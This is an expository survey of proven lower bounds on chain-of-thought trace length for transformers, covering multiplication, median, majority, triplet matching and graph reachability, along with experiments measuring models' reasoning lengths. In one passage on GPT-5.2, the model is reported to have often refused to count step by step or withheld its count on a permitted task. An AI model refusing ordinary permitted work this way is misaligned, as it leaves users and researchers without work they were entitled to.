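Schoolbook multiplication in binary adds up shifted copies of the first number, one for every 1 in the second. The table shows 1001 × 0011 (9 × 3), then the same multiplication after one bit of the first number changes from 0 to 1 (13 × 3).

| | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 × 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1001 × 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
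| Sum, 27 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1101 × 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1101 × 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum, 39 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product of two four-bit numbers has up to eight bits, so the column for 8 is in the middle. Its bit changes from 1 to 0 because there is now a second 1 above it. Five of the eight possible single-bit flips to 9 × 3 change this bit, some through carries. The last bit of the product depends only on the last bits of the two numbers.

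For $N$-digit numbers with bits $x_i$ and $y_j$, numbered from 0 on the right, the product is

$$XY = \sum_k 2^k \sum_{i+j=k} x_i y_j .$$

Ignoring carries, each digit is the parity of the terms in its column. The middle column, $k = N-1$, has $N$ terms, more than any other. Amiri and colleagues estimated each digit's average sensitivity numerically and found that it peaks in the middle, at about $N$ of the $2N$ input bits.

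They proved that a hard-attention transformer needs $\Omega(N)$ tokens to find just the middle digit. In their proof, they assert without argument that fixing a small fraction of the bits can't determine this digit, but we can check it. Suppose we have fixed fewer than about $N/4$ bits, an eighth of the input. About $N$ pairs of bits $x_i$ and $y_j$ satisfy $i + j = N-1$, and each fixed bit rules out at most four of them, so there is a pair where both bits are free, along with the three bits to the right of each. We set these eight bits to 0 and the other free bits to anything.

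The last $N$ digits of the product form a number below $2^N$, and we want to change its leading digit. Turning on $x_i$ or $y_j$ alone adds less than $2^N/16$ to this number. Turning on both adds those two small amounts plus $2^{N-1}$, which is half the range. This flips the leading digit unless the two small amounts by themselves would have moved the number into the other half. In that case the number is close to the boundary, and turning on $x_{i-1}$ and $y_j$ instead adds about a quarter of the range, which moves it across.

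The bound does not apply to addition because fixing a few bits is enough to determine any digit of a sum. We fix the two bits in the digit's column and set both bits in the column to its right to 0, so that no carry can arrive. A hard-attention head can also find carries without a chain of thought. Once an earlier layer has paired up the bits, the head attends to the nearest column to the right where the two bits are equal. A carry arrives if both are 1, but not if both are 0. In 0111 + 0001, the carry into the leftmost column comes from the rightmost column, three places away, and the head finds it in one step.

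The theorem is less informative about a model that writes out the whole product. The $2N$ digits of the answer already satisfy a linear bound, and the digits written first might serve as a trace for the later ones. Amiri and colleagues conjecture that the earlier digits don't help, because each product digit is almost uncorrelated with any combination of input digits and earlier product digits. If so, a hard-attention transformer can't produce the product directly, even with a constant number of extra tokens. Their numerical tests support the conjecture, but they haven't proved it.

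### A trace of N log N tokens

A schoolbook trace writes $N$ rows of digits and takes $\Theta(N^2)$ tokens. Amiri and colleagues constructed one with $\Theta(N \log N)$ tokens using the Fourier transform, which turns the sums over columns into separate multiplications. Their version works modulo a prime $p$. It replaces the digits $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ by

$$A_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} a_j\,\omega^{jk} \pmod p,$$

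where $\omega$ is a number whose powers return to 1 after exactly $n$ steps. For 10 × 11 in binary (2 × 3), they use $p = 5$ and $n = 4$, and we can take $\omega = 2$, whose powers are 1, 2, 4, 3. The trace then goes through these steps:

1. Reverse both numbers and pad them with zeros, which gives 0 1 0 0 and 1 1 0 0.
2. Transform them into 1 2 4 3 and 2 3 0 4.
3. Multiply the two lists entry by entry modulo 5, which gives 2 1 0 2.
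4. Undo the transform, which gives 0 1 1 0.
5. Carry where necessary and reverse the order. Here the result is 0110, or 6.

The fast Fourier transform takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, and each value in a round combines two values from the round before. Which two it combines depends only on its position, so hard-attention heads can look them up at fixed places. For 1,024 digits, $N^2$ is about a million and $N \log_2 N$ is about 10,000, but the constant factors are large. The complete trace that Amiri and colleagues print for 2 × 3 has 63 tokens, some of which are position labels that made training easier. It includes the finished transforms but not the intermediate rounds.

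The remaining factor of $\log N$ seems avoidable. The vocabulary already must grow with $N$ to hold numbers modulo $p$, so one token could stand for a block of $\log_2 N$ digits. Transforming $N/\log_2 N$ blocks takes $O(N)$ tokens, as does reading the digits in and writing the product out. The linear bound would then be tight. A faster transform would also shorten the digit-by-digit trace. In November 2026 OpenAI published one that takes about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ steps, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. The trace could use this transform if it also works modulo a prime.

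### The median

The median task is to find the middle of $N$ numbers in sorted order, where each number has $B$ bits. A TC0 circuit can do this without intermediate steps by comparing all pairs and picking the number with the right count of others below it. The trace of Amiri and colleagues lists the numbers from the smallest up to the median. For 343, 019 and 852, it is 019, 343. Each token takes one hard-attention look-up. The head scores smaller numbers higher, but gives the lowest score to numbers no larger than the last one listed. The trace has about $N/2$ tokens.

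For the lower bound, fixing $N/10$ bits leaves at least nine tenths of the numbers completely free, and the median depends on whether we set those numbers all to 00…0 or all to 11…1. The trace therefore needs $\Omega(N)$ tokens, so the bound is tight. With $B = 1$, the task is majority.

This proof works only if $B$ stays constant as $N$ grows, because $N/10$ bits must be a fixed fraction of the $BN$ bits in the input. If the $N$ numbers are all different, $B$ must be at least $\log_2 N$, and a vanishing fraction of the input bits can then determine the median. Suppose $N$ is odd, just over half the numbers start with 0, the rest start with 1, and one number in the first group is 0111…1. That number is the median whatever the other bits are, and this fixes only $N + B - 1$ bits. The general theorem therefore does not give the linear bound when $B$ grows with $N$.

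A separate argument suggests that such inputs are hard to learn without a trace. If the numbers are long enough that they rarely coincide, flipping the leading bit of a small number moves it into the upper half. The median then shifts to the next number, whose last bit is different about half the time. Amiri and colleagues conclude that the last bit of the median has an average sensitivity of at least about $N/2$, so Hahn and Rofin's theory predicts that it is also hard for soft-attention transformers to learn.

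### Paths in a directed graph

The reachability task is to decide whether a directed graph has a path from one given vertex to another. The input lists the graph's edges, with each vertex named by a binary number. Fixing a small part of the input can determine the answer, since a single edge from the first vertex to the second is enough. The proof therefore uses only a family of graphs that encode parity.

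For $N$ bits, the graph has $N+1$ columns with two vertices each, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A 0 connects each vertex to the one of the same kind in the next column, and a 1 connects it to the other kind. The three bits 1 0 1 give this graph with eight vertices, in which every edge points to the right:

```
E1   E2 ---- E3   E4
  \ /          \ /
   X            X
  / \          / \
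O1   O2 ---- O3   O4
```

The path from E1 goes through O2 and O3 to E4, so the number of 1s is even. If the middle bit changes to 1, the horizontal edges cross as well and the path ends at O4. E4 is reachable from E1 exactly when the number of 1s is even, so flipping any bit changes whether it is reachable.

From this family, Amiri and colleagues derive a lower bound of $\Omega(|E| \log |V|)$ tokens, where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $|V|$ the number of vertices. This is linear in the length of the input, because each edge takes about $2\log_2 |V|$ symbols. But the parity encoding alone doesn't explain the logarithm. If the edge order and vertex names are fixed, the symbol that each bit affects is always at the same position in the input, and a model can follow the path with one token per bit. The logarithm would have to come from graphs with varying names or a varying order, and the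 proof doesn't show how.

Breadth-first search gives the matching upper bound. The trace first translates every vertex name from binary into a single token, which takes $O(|E| \log |V|)$ tokens. It then copies all edges that leave the starting vertex, then all edges that leave the endpoint of the first copied edge, and so on until the target appears. On the graph above, it copies E1→O2, O2→O3 and O3→E4. Each token also records how far the search has got through the copied edges, because the model can't delete edges it has dealt with.

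Reachability in general is complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in logarithmic memory. Theorists expect NL-complete problems to lie outside TC0, but a lower bound based on that expectation would be conditional. The lower bound here is unconditional because it rests on the bound for parity. However, it applies only to hard attention. The graphs that encode parity are an easy special case inside TC0, so a soft-attention transformer might solve them without a chain of thought.

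None of these bounds grows faster than the input length, and none could under assumptions this permissive. If the vocabulary can grow without limit, a single token can represent everything read so far, so a model can read one symbol per token and solve any task with about as many tokens as the input has symbols. With a smaller vocabulary, longer traces may be necessary, but Amiri and colleagues point out that proving this would also show that Turing machines need more than linear time for the same task. Such bounds are notoriously hard to prove. Even for general Boolean circuits, the known bounds on comparable problems were only linear until November 2026. An OpenAI paper from that month appears to prove that detecting duplicates in a list takes at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates for some positive $a$, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, but specialists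 have not yet confirmed the proof.

### Small trained models

Amiri and colleagues trained small soft-attention transformers on all three tasks, with and without a trace.

| Task | Input sizes | Without a trace | With the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | up to 16 binary digits | middle digits often wrong | 99.8% to 99.96% correct for 8 to 16 digits |
| Median | 1 to 99 three-digit decimal numbers, or 6 to 398 tokens | failed | succeeded at every length |
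| Reachability | 5 to 35 vertices | chance, except about 90% for 5 vertices | near-perfect, except about 90% for 5 vertices |

On 12-digit products without a trace, the models got the digits at both ends exactly right and made their mistakes in the middle, where sensitivity is highest. With the Fourier trace, accuracy was 99.84% for 12 digits and 99.83% for 16. The 16-digit result is stronger evidence that the models learned a method, because they trained on 5 million of about 4.3 billion possible pairs, whereas the 50,000 training examples for 8 digits cover three quarters of all possible pairs.

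The median models had three layers and four heads. They always succeeded when the trace kept the full list, but some runs failed once it kept only every second number. The reachability models had four layers and searched random directed acyclic graphs. Their result for five vertices may be due to how few graphs of that size exist to train on. These models used decimal vertex names and skipped the translation step, so the experiment doesn't test the factor of $\log |V|$.

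Successful runs like these show that training can find the constructed traces at the sizes tested, but not how the shortest possible trace grows. Between 8 and 16 digits, $\log_2 N$ only rises from 3 to 4, so constant factors could easily hide the difference between $N$ and $N \log N$. Failures without a trace are weaker evidence still, because another training method may succeed. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model on traces that they gradually removed, which raised its accuracy on four-digit decimal products without a trace from under 1% to 100%.

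Results from larger models were consistent with the theory but weren't a strong test of it. Amiri and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini to multiply numbers of 3 to 9 decimal digits and to find medians "manually". The traces that led to correct answers grew at least linearly with input size. DeepSeek-R1 multiplied using the quadratic schoolbook method, and its accuracy dropped sharply from 10 digits onwards.

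Each of the small median models worked at only one input length, and a method that works at one length may fail at another. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) arranges binary multiplication on a grid so that each step changes a cell using only its neighbours. Wei trained several small networks, including transformers, to predict single steps for numbers of 2 to 6 bits. The transformers predicted these steps perfectly, but when Wei ran them repeatedly to multiply longer numbers, accuracy fell to zero. A convolutional network with 321 parameters, trained on the same steps, correctly multiplied every pair of 4,096-bit numbers in the test.

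## Majority, triplet matching and reachability under limited information flow

The bounds for multiplication, median and reachability assume hard attention. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) proposed a model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), that instead limits how much information can pass from earlier parts of the text to later ones. The paper also defined a version of BAPO that writes a trace. Tomlinson and colleagues used that version to prove that three tasks need traces at least proportional in length to the input.

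### Cutting the text in two

Cut a text of $n$ tokens anywhere, say after token $k$. The part before the cut is the prefix and the part after it is the suffix. In a decoder, positions in the prefix can't see the suffix, so whatever they compute has to be useful for every possible continuation. The model allows information to cross the cut in only two ways:

- a summary of $a$ bits, computed from the prefix alone;
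- up to $b$ tokens of the prefix, which attention selects by score. A token's score may depend on the token, its position and the entire suffix, but not on the other tokens in the prefix.

If $f$ produces the summary, $G$ is the set of attended tokens with their positions, and $h$ produces the output, then

$$\text{next token} = h\big(f(x_1 \dots x_k),\; G,\; x_{k+1} \dots x_n,\; k\big).$$

The summary, the scores and $h$ can be any functions. But the output must be correct for every cut and every way of breaking ties between scores, and $a$ and $b$ must stay constant as the input grows.

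Some tasks need very little bandwidth. If the text ends with an index and the task is to report the token at that index, the model needs only one attended token and no summary. Checking whether two strings are equal takes one bit and one token. The model uses attention to find a token that differs from its counterpart in the suffix, and the bit indicates whether any mismatch lies entirely within the prefix.

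Schnabel and colleagues add a trace by applying the same functions repeatedly and appending each output to the text, so every trace token is subject to the same limits.

### Evidence from language models

The transformer architecture does not require such a small bandwidth. A layer with 32 heads, 128 entries per head and 16-bit numbers outputs 65,536 bits at each position. Schnabel and colleagues conjecture that trained models can accurately use only a small part of this capacity, which they call the effective bandwidth. They cite theoretical work suggesting that attention heads tend to represent dependencies among only a few tokens, and Hahn's result that the influence of a single token shrinks as the input grows.

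Their main evidence comes from experiments with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 models, which had to answer without a chain of thought. They tested 100 instances of each task at each of four sizes, from 6 to 200. Most models did well at every size on tasks that need little bandwidth, such as looking up an item by its index or comparing two lists. On three tasks that need more, no model did better than guessing at size 200. Similarly, models were much better at finding the one negative hotel review in a collection than at judging whether most reviews were positive.

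These results fit the conjecture, but they could have other explanations, and Schnabel and colleagues say they don't know what causes the limit.

### Three tasks

The three tasks on which the models failed are also the ones for which Tomlinson and colleagues proved bounds:

- **Majority.** Decide whether a string of $n$ bits has more 1s than 0s.
- **Triplet matching, or Match3.** Given $n$ numbers and a modulus, decide whether two of the earlier numbers and the last one add up to a multiple of the modulus. With modulus 10, the list 7, 4, 1, 9, 5 has a match because 4 + 1 + 5 = 10. If the last number is 8, there is none.
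- **Reachability.** Decide whether a directed graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges has a path from one given node to another. The input has one token for each edge, followed by the two nodes.

Without a trace, majority requires a summary that grows with the input. A count of the 1s in the prefix is sufficient, and storing it takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. Schnabel and colleagues proved that the summary can't grow more slowly than this, even if attention can fetch up to $n^{0.99}$ tokens.

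Match3 is hard because attention scores each prefix token separately. If the task were to find a number that cancels the last number, attention could find it directly, since the last number is always in the suffix. With three numbers, whether a prefix token is useful depends on whether its partner is also in the prefix.

### Five prefixes and four summaries

The lower-bound proof for majority finds two inputs with different correct answers on which the model must behave identically. Suppose that a model with $a = 2$ always answers within $c$ tokens, counting the answer. Because the model has to work for every cut, we can keep the cut at the same place in the input throughout the trace. All trace tokens then fall in the suffix, so the prefix and its summary never change, and only attention can bring new information across the cut.

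We prepare five prefixes. Each contains the same block of masking bits, with equally many 0s and 1s, and five open bits that differ between prefixes. We pair each prefix with a suffix.

| Prefix | Open bits | Its suffix | 1s among these ten bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11111 | 00001 | 6 |
| B | 01111 | 00011 | 6 |
| C | 00111 | 00111 | 6 |
| D | 00011 | 01111 | 6 |
| E | 00001 | 11111 | 6 |

Two bits allow only four different summaries, so at least two of the five prefixes share one. For example, if the summary is the number of 1s in the prefix modulo 4, then A and E share a summary, because A has four more 1s than E. With the suffix 00001, A has six 1s among the ten bits and E has two, so the right answers differ even though the summary and the suffix are the same.

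This works for any two prefixes that share a summary. We give both prefixes the suffix that belongs to the one with more 1s. The input that starts with that prefix then has six 1s out of ten, while the other input has at most five, which is not a majority.

### Masking tokens

The masking bits prevent attention from revealing the difference by fetching an open bit. A score depends only on the bit, its position and the suffix, so for a given suffix we can compute the score of every assignment, such as "position 17 contains a 1", without knowing the prefix. We take the highest-scoring assignment and fix its position to that bit, then do the same for the next highest, until $b$ of the fixed bits score at least as high as any bit in an open position could. Attention then selects only masking bits, which are the same in all five prefixes. The parity proof for hard attention similarly fixes bits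 to control what the heads select.

The summary, the attended tokens and the suffix determine the first trace token. Once the model appends this token, the scores may change, so we fix up to $b$ more positions to control the second token. We continue like this for all $c$ tokens.

We don't know in advance which summary two prefixes will share or which suffix we will need, so we carry out the procedure for all four summaries with each of the five suffixes. This gives 20 simulated traces and at most $20bc$ fixed positions. The fixed bits may not be evenly split between 0s and 1s, so we add more until there are exactly $20bc$ of each. With the five open bits and the five suffix bits, the input has $40bc + 10$ bits.

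On inputs of this length, two prefixes with the same summary lead to the same first trace token, then the same second one, and so on up to the answer, which is wrong for one of them. For inputs of even length, a correct model therefore needs

$$c > \frac{n - 10}{40\,b}.$$

With $b = 1$ and 10,010 bits, that is more than 250 tokens.

The constant gets worse quickly as the summary grows. With $a$ bits, the number 40 becomes $2 \cdot 2^a(2^a + 1)$, which is about 2.1 million for $a = 10$. With a 10-bit summary, the proof does not exclude an immediate answer even for an input of a million bits, and for 1,000 input bits the model can answer immediately because the count fits in the summary. The linear bound holds for any constant bandwidth, but at practical input lengths it is informative only if the bandwidth is tiny.

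### The other two tasks

For Match3, we vary which numbers appear in the prefix. With $a = 2$ and modulus 100, we use the pairs 10 and 90, 20 and 79, and 30 and 68. The first pair matches only if the last number is 0, the second only if it is 1, and the third only if it is 2. Mixed pairs, such as 10 and 79, match none of these last numbers. A prefix can contain or omit each pair, so there are eight prefixes but only four summaries, and two prefixes must share a summary. Some pair appears in only one of these two, so their correct answers differ when the last number matches that pair. The actual proof uses modulus $n^2$, which leaves enough numbers for masking tokens that don't create matches.

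For reachability with $a = 2$, the graph consists of eight long parallel chains. Masking takes up at most half the edges, so at some step along the chains at least four of the eight edges are still open. We can connect these in $4! = 24$ ways. Two of these graphs share a summary, and some starting node leads to different ends in the two graphs. We choose the suffix to query that node and one of those ends. With $b = 1$, this gives a lower bound of $m/512$ tokens, or about 195 for 100,000 edges.

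More layers of attention don't change which of these tasks are hard. Schnabel and colleagues proved that, without a trace, constant bandwidth isn't enough for any of the three, even with any constant number of attention rounds that each use what the previous one fetched. The proof only needs more masking tokens. But a hard task doesn't always need a linear trace. Pointer chasing, for example, takes only one token per move.

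### Copying the input

The basic model is too powerful when it can write a trace. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that it can then solve any yes-or-no problem with $n + 1$ tokens, including problems that no computer can solve.

The trace copies the input and then gives the answer. If the cut falls within the copy, the prefix contains the whole original. The summary function has unlimited computing power, so it can solve the problem and pass on the answer in one bit. If the cut falls within the original, the suffix contains the whole copy, and $h$ can solve the problem there. Copying requires attending to only one token at a time.

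A real transformer gains no such advantage from copying, because the layers that process the prefix have the same limits as those that process the suffix. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore add a self-consistency rule. If we cut the prefix at any earlier point, the summary of the whole prefix must be computable from the summary of the shorter prefix, together with $b$ attended tokens and the tokens between the two cuts.

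Suppose the model has copied a quarter of the input, and the summary at that point is supposed to be the answer. We cut again, halfway through the original input. The left side has only the first half, and the right side has the second half and a copy of the first quarter, so neither side has the whole input. Computing the summary is therefore about as hard as solving the original problem without a copy.

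The rule applies to the summary function itself at every earlier cut. If it required only that *some* bandwidth-limited model could compute the summary, that model could use the copying trick too, and writing the input three times would again solve every problem.

The lower bounds are unaffected, because adding a rule can't make a task easier. The upper bounds change considerably:

| Task | Lower bound | Upper bound, basic model | Upper bound, self-consistent model |
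|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | $\Omega(n)$ | $n + 1$ | $O(n \log n)$ |
| Match3 | $\Omega(n)$ | $n + 1$ | $O(n)$ |
| Reachability | $\Omega(m)$ | $m + 3$ | $O(n^2)$ |

### Traces that obey the rule

The constructions for the self-consistent model use no summary at all, so they satisfy the rule automatically.

For Match3, the trace lists each number's required partner, followed by whether that partner is present. For 7, 4, 1, 9, 5 with modulus 10, the partner of 7 is 8, which is absent, and the partner of 4 is 1, which is present. This takes at most about $2n$ tokens, so the linear bound is tight.

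For reachability, the model performs a graph search in its trace. Each time it moves to a new node, it rewrites the status of all $n$ nodes, which takes up to $n^2$ tokens in total. This matches the lower bound if the graph has on the order of $n^2$ edges. For a sparse graph with $n = 1{,}000$ nodes and $m = 3{,}000$ edges, $n^2$ is a million, while $m + n$ is 4,000. It is an open question whether a trace of length proportional to $m + n$ would suffice.

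For majority, the trace counts the 1s in binary and rewrites the counter after every input bit, which takes about 10,000 tokens for 1,024 bits. Tomlinson and colleagues conjecture that the factor of $\log n$ is necessary with a binary vocabulary, but it appears avoidable. The trace can instead add the bits in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Each round has half as many sums as the last, each one digit longer, so the total is about $3n$ tokens, or 3,059 for 1,024 bits. A final comparison with $n/2$ adds a few more. For each token, attention must fetch two digits from known positions, and the latest token can record the carry. If this is right, the linear bound for majority is tight as well.

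All these results require the trace vocabulary to be at most a constant factor larger than the input vocabulary. It must therefore stay constant for majority, but may grow like $n^2$ for reachability, where the input already has a separate token for every possible edge. If the vocabulary could grow freely, the model could solve any problem in about $n$ tokens by recording everything read so far in a single token, as a hard-attention transformer can. The self-consistency rule wouldn't prevent this, because it needs no summary. The lower-bound proofs don't depend on the vocabulary size. Even if a single token can store the count, the trace for majority must be linear, because each step brings in at most $b$ new bits.

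### Parity takes one bit

Parity needs no trace in this model. The summary is the parity of the prefix, and $h$ combines it with the bits in the suffix. This satisfies the self-consistency rule, since the parity of a longer prefix follows from the parity of a shorter one and the bits in between. The same argument works for every other finite automaton, with its current state as the summary. The automaton that tracks the order of five objects has 120 states, so a 7-bit summary is enough. But a log-precision transformer can't track that order without a trace if TC0 ≠ NC1.

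The discrepancy arises because the model limits how much information crosses a cut but not the work needed to compute it. The parity of 1,000 bits is a single bit, but it depends on all 1,000. The self-consistency rule allows the summary to change at every position, as the state of a recurrent layer does, so the summary can be updated 1,000 times without any tokens being written. A transformer has to compute the same bit in a fixed number of layers.

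For majority, the bandwidth-limited model is too weak in another respect, because its attention delivers a few individual tokens, whereas a soft-attention head can average over all of them. Kozachinskiy and colleagues showed that one layer of soft attention can compute majority but not parity, yet majority is harder than parity in the bandwidth-limited model.

Experiments with small trained transformers also contradict the model's ranking. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), which shares two authors with the original proposal, reports that four-layer transformers could not learn parity even for 8 bits. With 65,536 training examples, their training accuracy stayed between 50% and 59%. Small transformers did learn majority, and some trained on at most 32 bits were still accurate at 256. Large pretrained language models that answered without reasoning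 failed on both tasks as the inputs grew.

The prediction for majority is therefore right for these language models but wrong for transformers in general. This is compatible with the conjecture of Schnabel and colleagues, which is about what trained language models do, not what the architecture permits. They also caution that low bandwidth doesn't guarantee success, so the failures on parity don't refute the conjecture. But those failures do show that the model omits something important about why transformers fail.

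Altabaa and colleagues point out that no theorem connects the bandwidth-limited model to transformers. The linear bound for majority doesn't apply to a transformer that can average accurately, because such a transformer needs no trace to compute majority. A log-precision transformer does need a trace for reachability if, as theorists expect, the problem lies outside TC0. But that argument only shows that the trace must grow faster than $\log n$. The linear bound for reachability depends on the limited bandwidth or, in the version of Amiri and colleagues, on hard attention.

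## Shortening the written trace

An experiment can count against a supposed minimum number of tokens but cannot establish one. If a trained model reliably solved majority with ten tokens at every input length, the linear bound would not describe that model. If it writes thousands of tokens, a much shorter trace may still work, but the model never learned to write it. The most informative measurements therefore come from trying to make models write less.

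### Three hard tasks on GPT-5.2

Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on majority, triplet matching and reachability, the three tasks for which they had proved linear bounds. They used inputs of size 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101, with 250 positive and 250 negative instances at each size. For reachability, the size is the number of nodes, and each node had at most three edges. Both companies hide the reasoning but report how many tokens it took. GPT-5.2 has a setting that turns reasoning off, while Gemini's lowest setting is 128 tokens. Anthropic's Claude models had neither a token count nor an off switch, so the experiment could not include them.

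The majority instances were as close to evenly split as possible. At size 101, positive instances had 51 ones and negative instances had 50, so a model that miscounted by one could easily get the answer wrong.

Without reasoning, or at Gemini's minimum reasoning setting, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning set to low, medium or high, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on all three tasks, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching for inputs of size 101, or roughly 80 to 90 tokens per input symbol. Its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75%.

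Gemini's curves for triplet matching and reachability flatten out, which looks like sublinear growth. This doesn't contradict the bounds, because Gemini used far more tokens than a linear trace requires. The curve also flattens if a model uses fewer unnecessary tokens per item on larger inputs. GPT-6.1 Sol's traces for lists of room swaps may have flattened for the same reason.

As a control, Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 three tasks that can be solved with constant bandwidth and no written trace. On two of them, finding the largest number in a list and checking whether two bit strings are equal, token use levelled off and accuracy stayed near-perfect. On the third, finding the rightmost even number, token use kept growing but was far lower than on the hard tasks. The researchers suggest the model was compensating for imperfect access to positions, which their theory assumes is perfect.

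In 2025, Amiri and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini as a similar check, reasoning that if a sublinear method existed, models trained to reason might have discovered it. The models' correct traces also grew at least linearly, but this is weak evidence against a sublinear method unless the training rewarded short traces.

A newer model without reasoning also got worse as inputs grew. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested the equivalence class problem, which is closely related to reachability, at sizes from 2 to 144. Gemini-3-Flash without reasoning had an error rate of about 22% at the largest size, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stayed below 1%.

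### Fixed word limits

To control the length of the trace, Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and had it write its steps in the reply. They tried three kinds of instruction:

- think step by step;
- use exactly 50, 100 or 200 words;
- follow a given algorithm, such as counting the 1s one at a time or searching the graph.

On triplet matching and reachability, instructions without a word limit gave high accuracy, with traces that grew roughly linearly. With limits of 50 and 100 words, the model recovered only part of the accuracy it lost by not reasoning. With a limit of 200 words, accuracy was near-perfect even at size 101, which suggests that the hidden reasoning was much longer than necessary.

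The failures at 50 words are consistent with linear growth, but the theorems don't predict them at these input sizes. For 100 bits, the majority proof requires only three tokens, including the answer, even with a two-bit summary and one attended token. For 303 edges, the reachability bound is less than one token. Either the true minimum is much higher than the proven bound, or the model could not use its 50 words efficiently.

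The triplet-matching instances were also much easier than the worst case. At size 101 the modulus was 203, and the positive lists consisted mostly of random numbers, so each number had about a 39% chance of having a partner. A model that checked ten numbers and answered "no" if none had a partner would be wrong on fewer than 1% of positive instances and on no negative ones. Because the modulus grew with the list, ten checks would work about as well at any larger size. A short trace was therefore enough for almost all of these instances, and GPT-5.2's linear traces reflect the method it used. The theorem concerns harder inputs, such as long lists with a single matching pair.

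Majority had no such shortcut, because the positive and negative instances differed by a single 1. But its written traces were uninformative. GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped straight to a wrong total, and in one reply it declined to give the count but still gave the right answer. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained or instructed the model not to reveal its reasoning. The model was nearly perfect with hidden reasoning, so it could evidently do the task.

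### Long traces on easy tasks

Traces can also grow when there is no theoretical reason for them to. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were adding numbers, checking nested brackets, computing parity and reporting the item at a given position in a list. Inputs had 2 to 500 items, with 100 instances per size.

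On all four tasks, the length of correct outputs grew roughly as a power of the input size. For looking up an item in a list by position, the exponent was between 0.52 and 0.57, so a list ten times as long produced an output 3.3 to 3.7 times as long. In the bandwidth-limited model, this task requires attending to only one token and needs no trace. Traces that grow with input size are therefore not enough to show that the task requires that growth.

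The averages include only correct answers, which may distort the exponents. If long traces fail more often on large inputs, excluding the failures makes the growth look slower than it is.

Larger models solved larger problems but did not write shorter traces. For addition, the typical length of list a model could handle rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. Laber and colleagues offer two explanations for why traces did not get shorter. The number of operations an algorithm needs may limit how short a trace can be, or training may reward correct answers without rewarding short traces. The first explanation would fit the lower bounds, but it can't explain why models write long traces to look up a single item.

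More tokens don't reliably improve accuracy either. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Kimi K2 consistently wrote the most tokens, but GPT-5 was the most accurate at every difficulty and the most economical with tokens.

In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) looked for the trace length at which a model is most often right. They used ten tasks that a finite automaton can solve, and varied the automaton's number of steps and number of states independently. Across eleven models, the best length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps but only 0.23 with the number of states. This fits the construction that simulates an automaton with one token per letter, however many states it has. But the correlation doesn't show whether the best length grows linearly or more slowly, since a length proportional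 to the square root of the number of steps would also correlate strongly with the number of steps.

Lee, Rush and Vafa fitted a linear formula to the best trace length and discarded answers whose traces were much longer or shorter than predicted. This raised DeepSeek-R1's average accuracy from 94.3% to 97.0%.

### Token complexity

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, proposed that every question has a minimum trace length for a given model, which they call its token complexity. They gave five models 500 questions from each of three mathematics benchmarks, and repeated every question with 31 different instructions about how to reason. These are some of GPT-4o's results on the questions from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro Math:

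| Instruction | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 10 | 42% |
| Only use bullet points | 185 | 75% |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79% |
| Only use numbers or equations | 222 | 79% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% |
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% |

When accuracy was plotted against trace length, most of the 31 instructions fell close to a single curve. Accuracy depended much less on the style of the trace than on the number of tokens.

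They found something close to a threshold for single questions. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with nearly every instruction that produced more than about 53 tokens, and wrong with the rest. They hypothesize that each question $i$ has a number $\tau_i$ such that the model answers correctly exactly when its trace has at least $\tau_i$ tokens. They estimated $\tau_i$ as the cut-off that best separates right from wrong answers. These cut-offs classified about 90% to 97% of the answers correctly, depending on the model and benchmark.

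Part of that success is automatic. If a model always gets a question right, or always gets it wrong, some cut-off fits all 31 results perfectly whether or not length matters. The estimates also depend on the instructions tested, so other instructions could lower them. Lee, Che and Peng acknowledge that the hypothesis can't hold for arbitrary text, since 100 tokens of blank space would not be expected to help.

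If the hypothesis is right, the most token-efficient strategy is to use exactly $\tau_i$ tokens on each question the model can solve and none on the others. Suppose three questions need 10, 50 and 300 tokens. Solving all three with a uniform length takes 300 tokens per question, while individual lengths average 120.

For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro Math, the estimated optimum was 121 tokens per question, about a fifth of what it wrote when asked to think step by step. Across models and benchmarks, the possible reduction ranged from 2.6-fold to 11.2-fold, but asking the models to be concise achieved only 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold.

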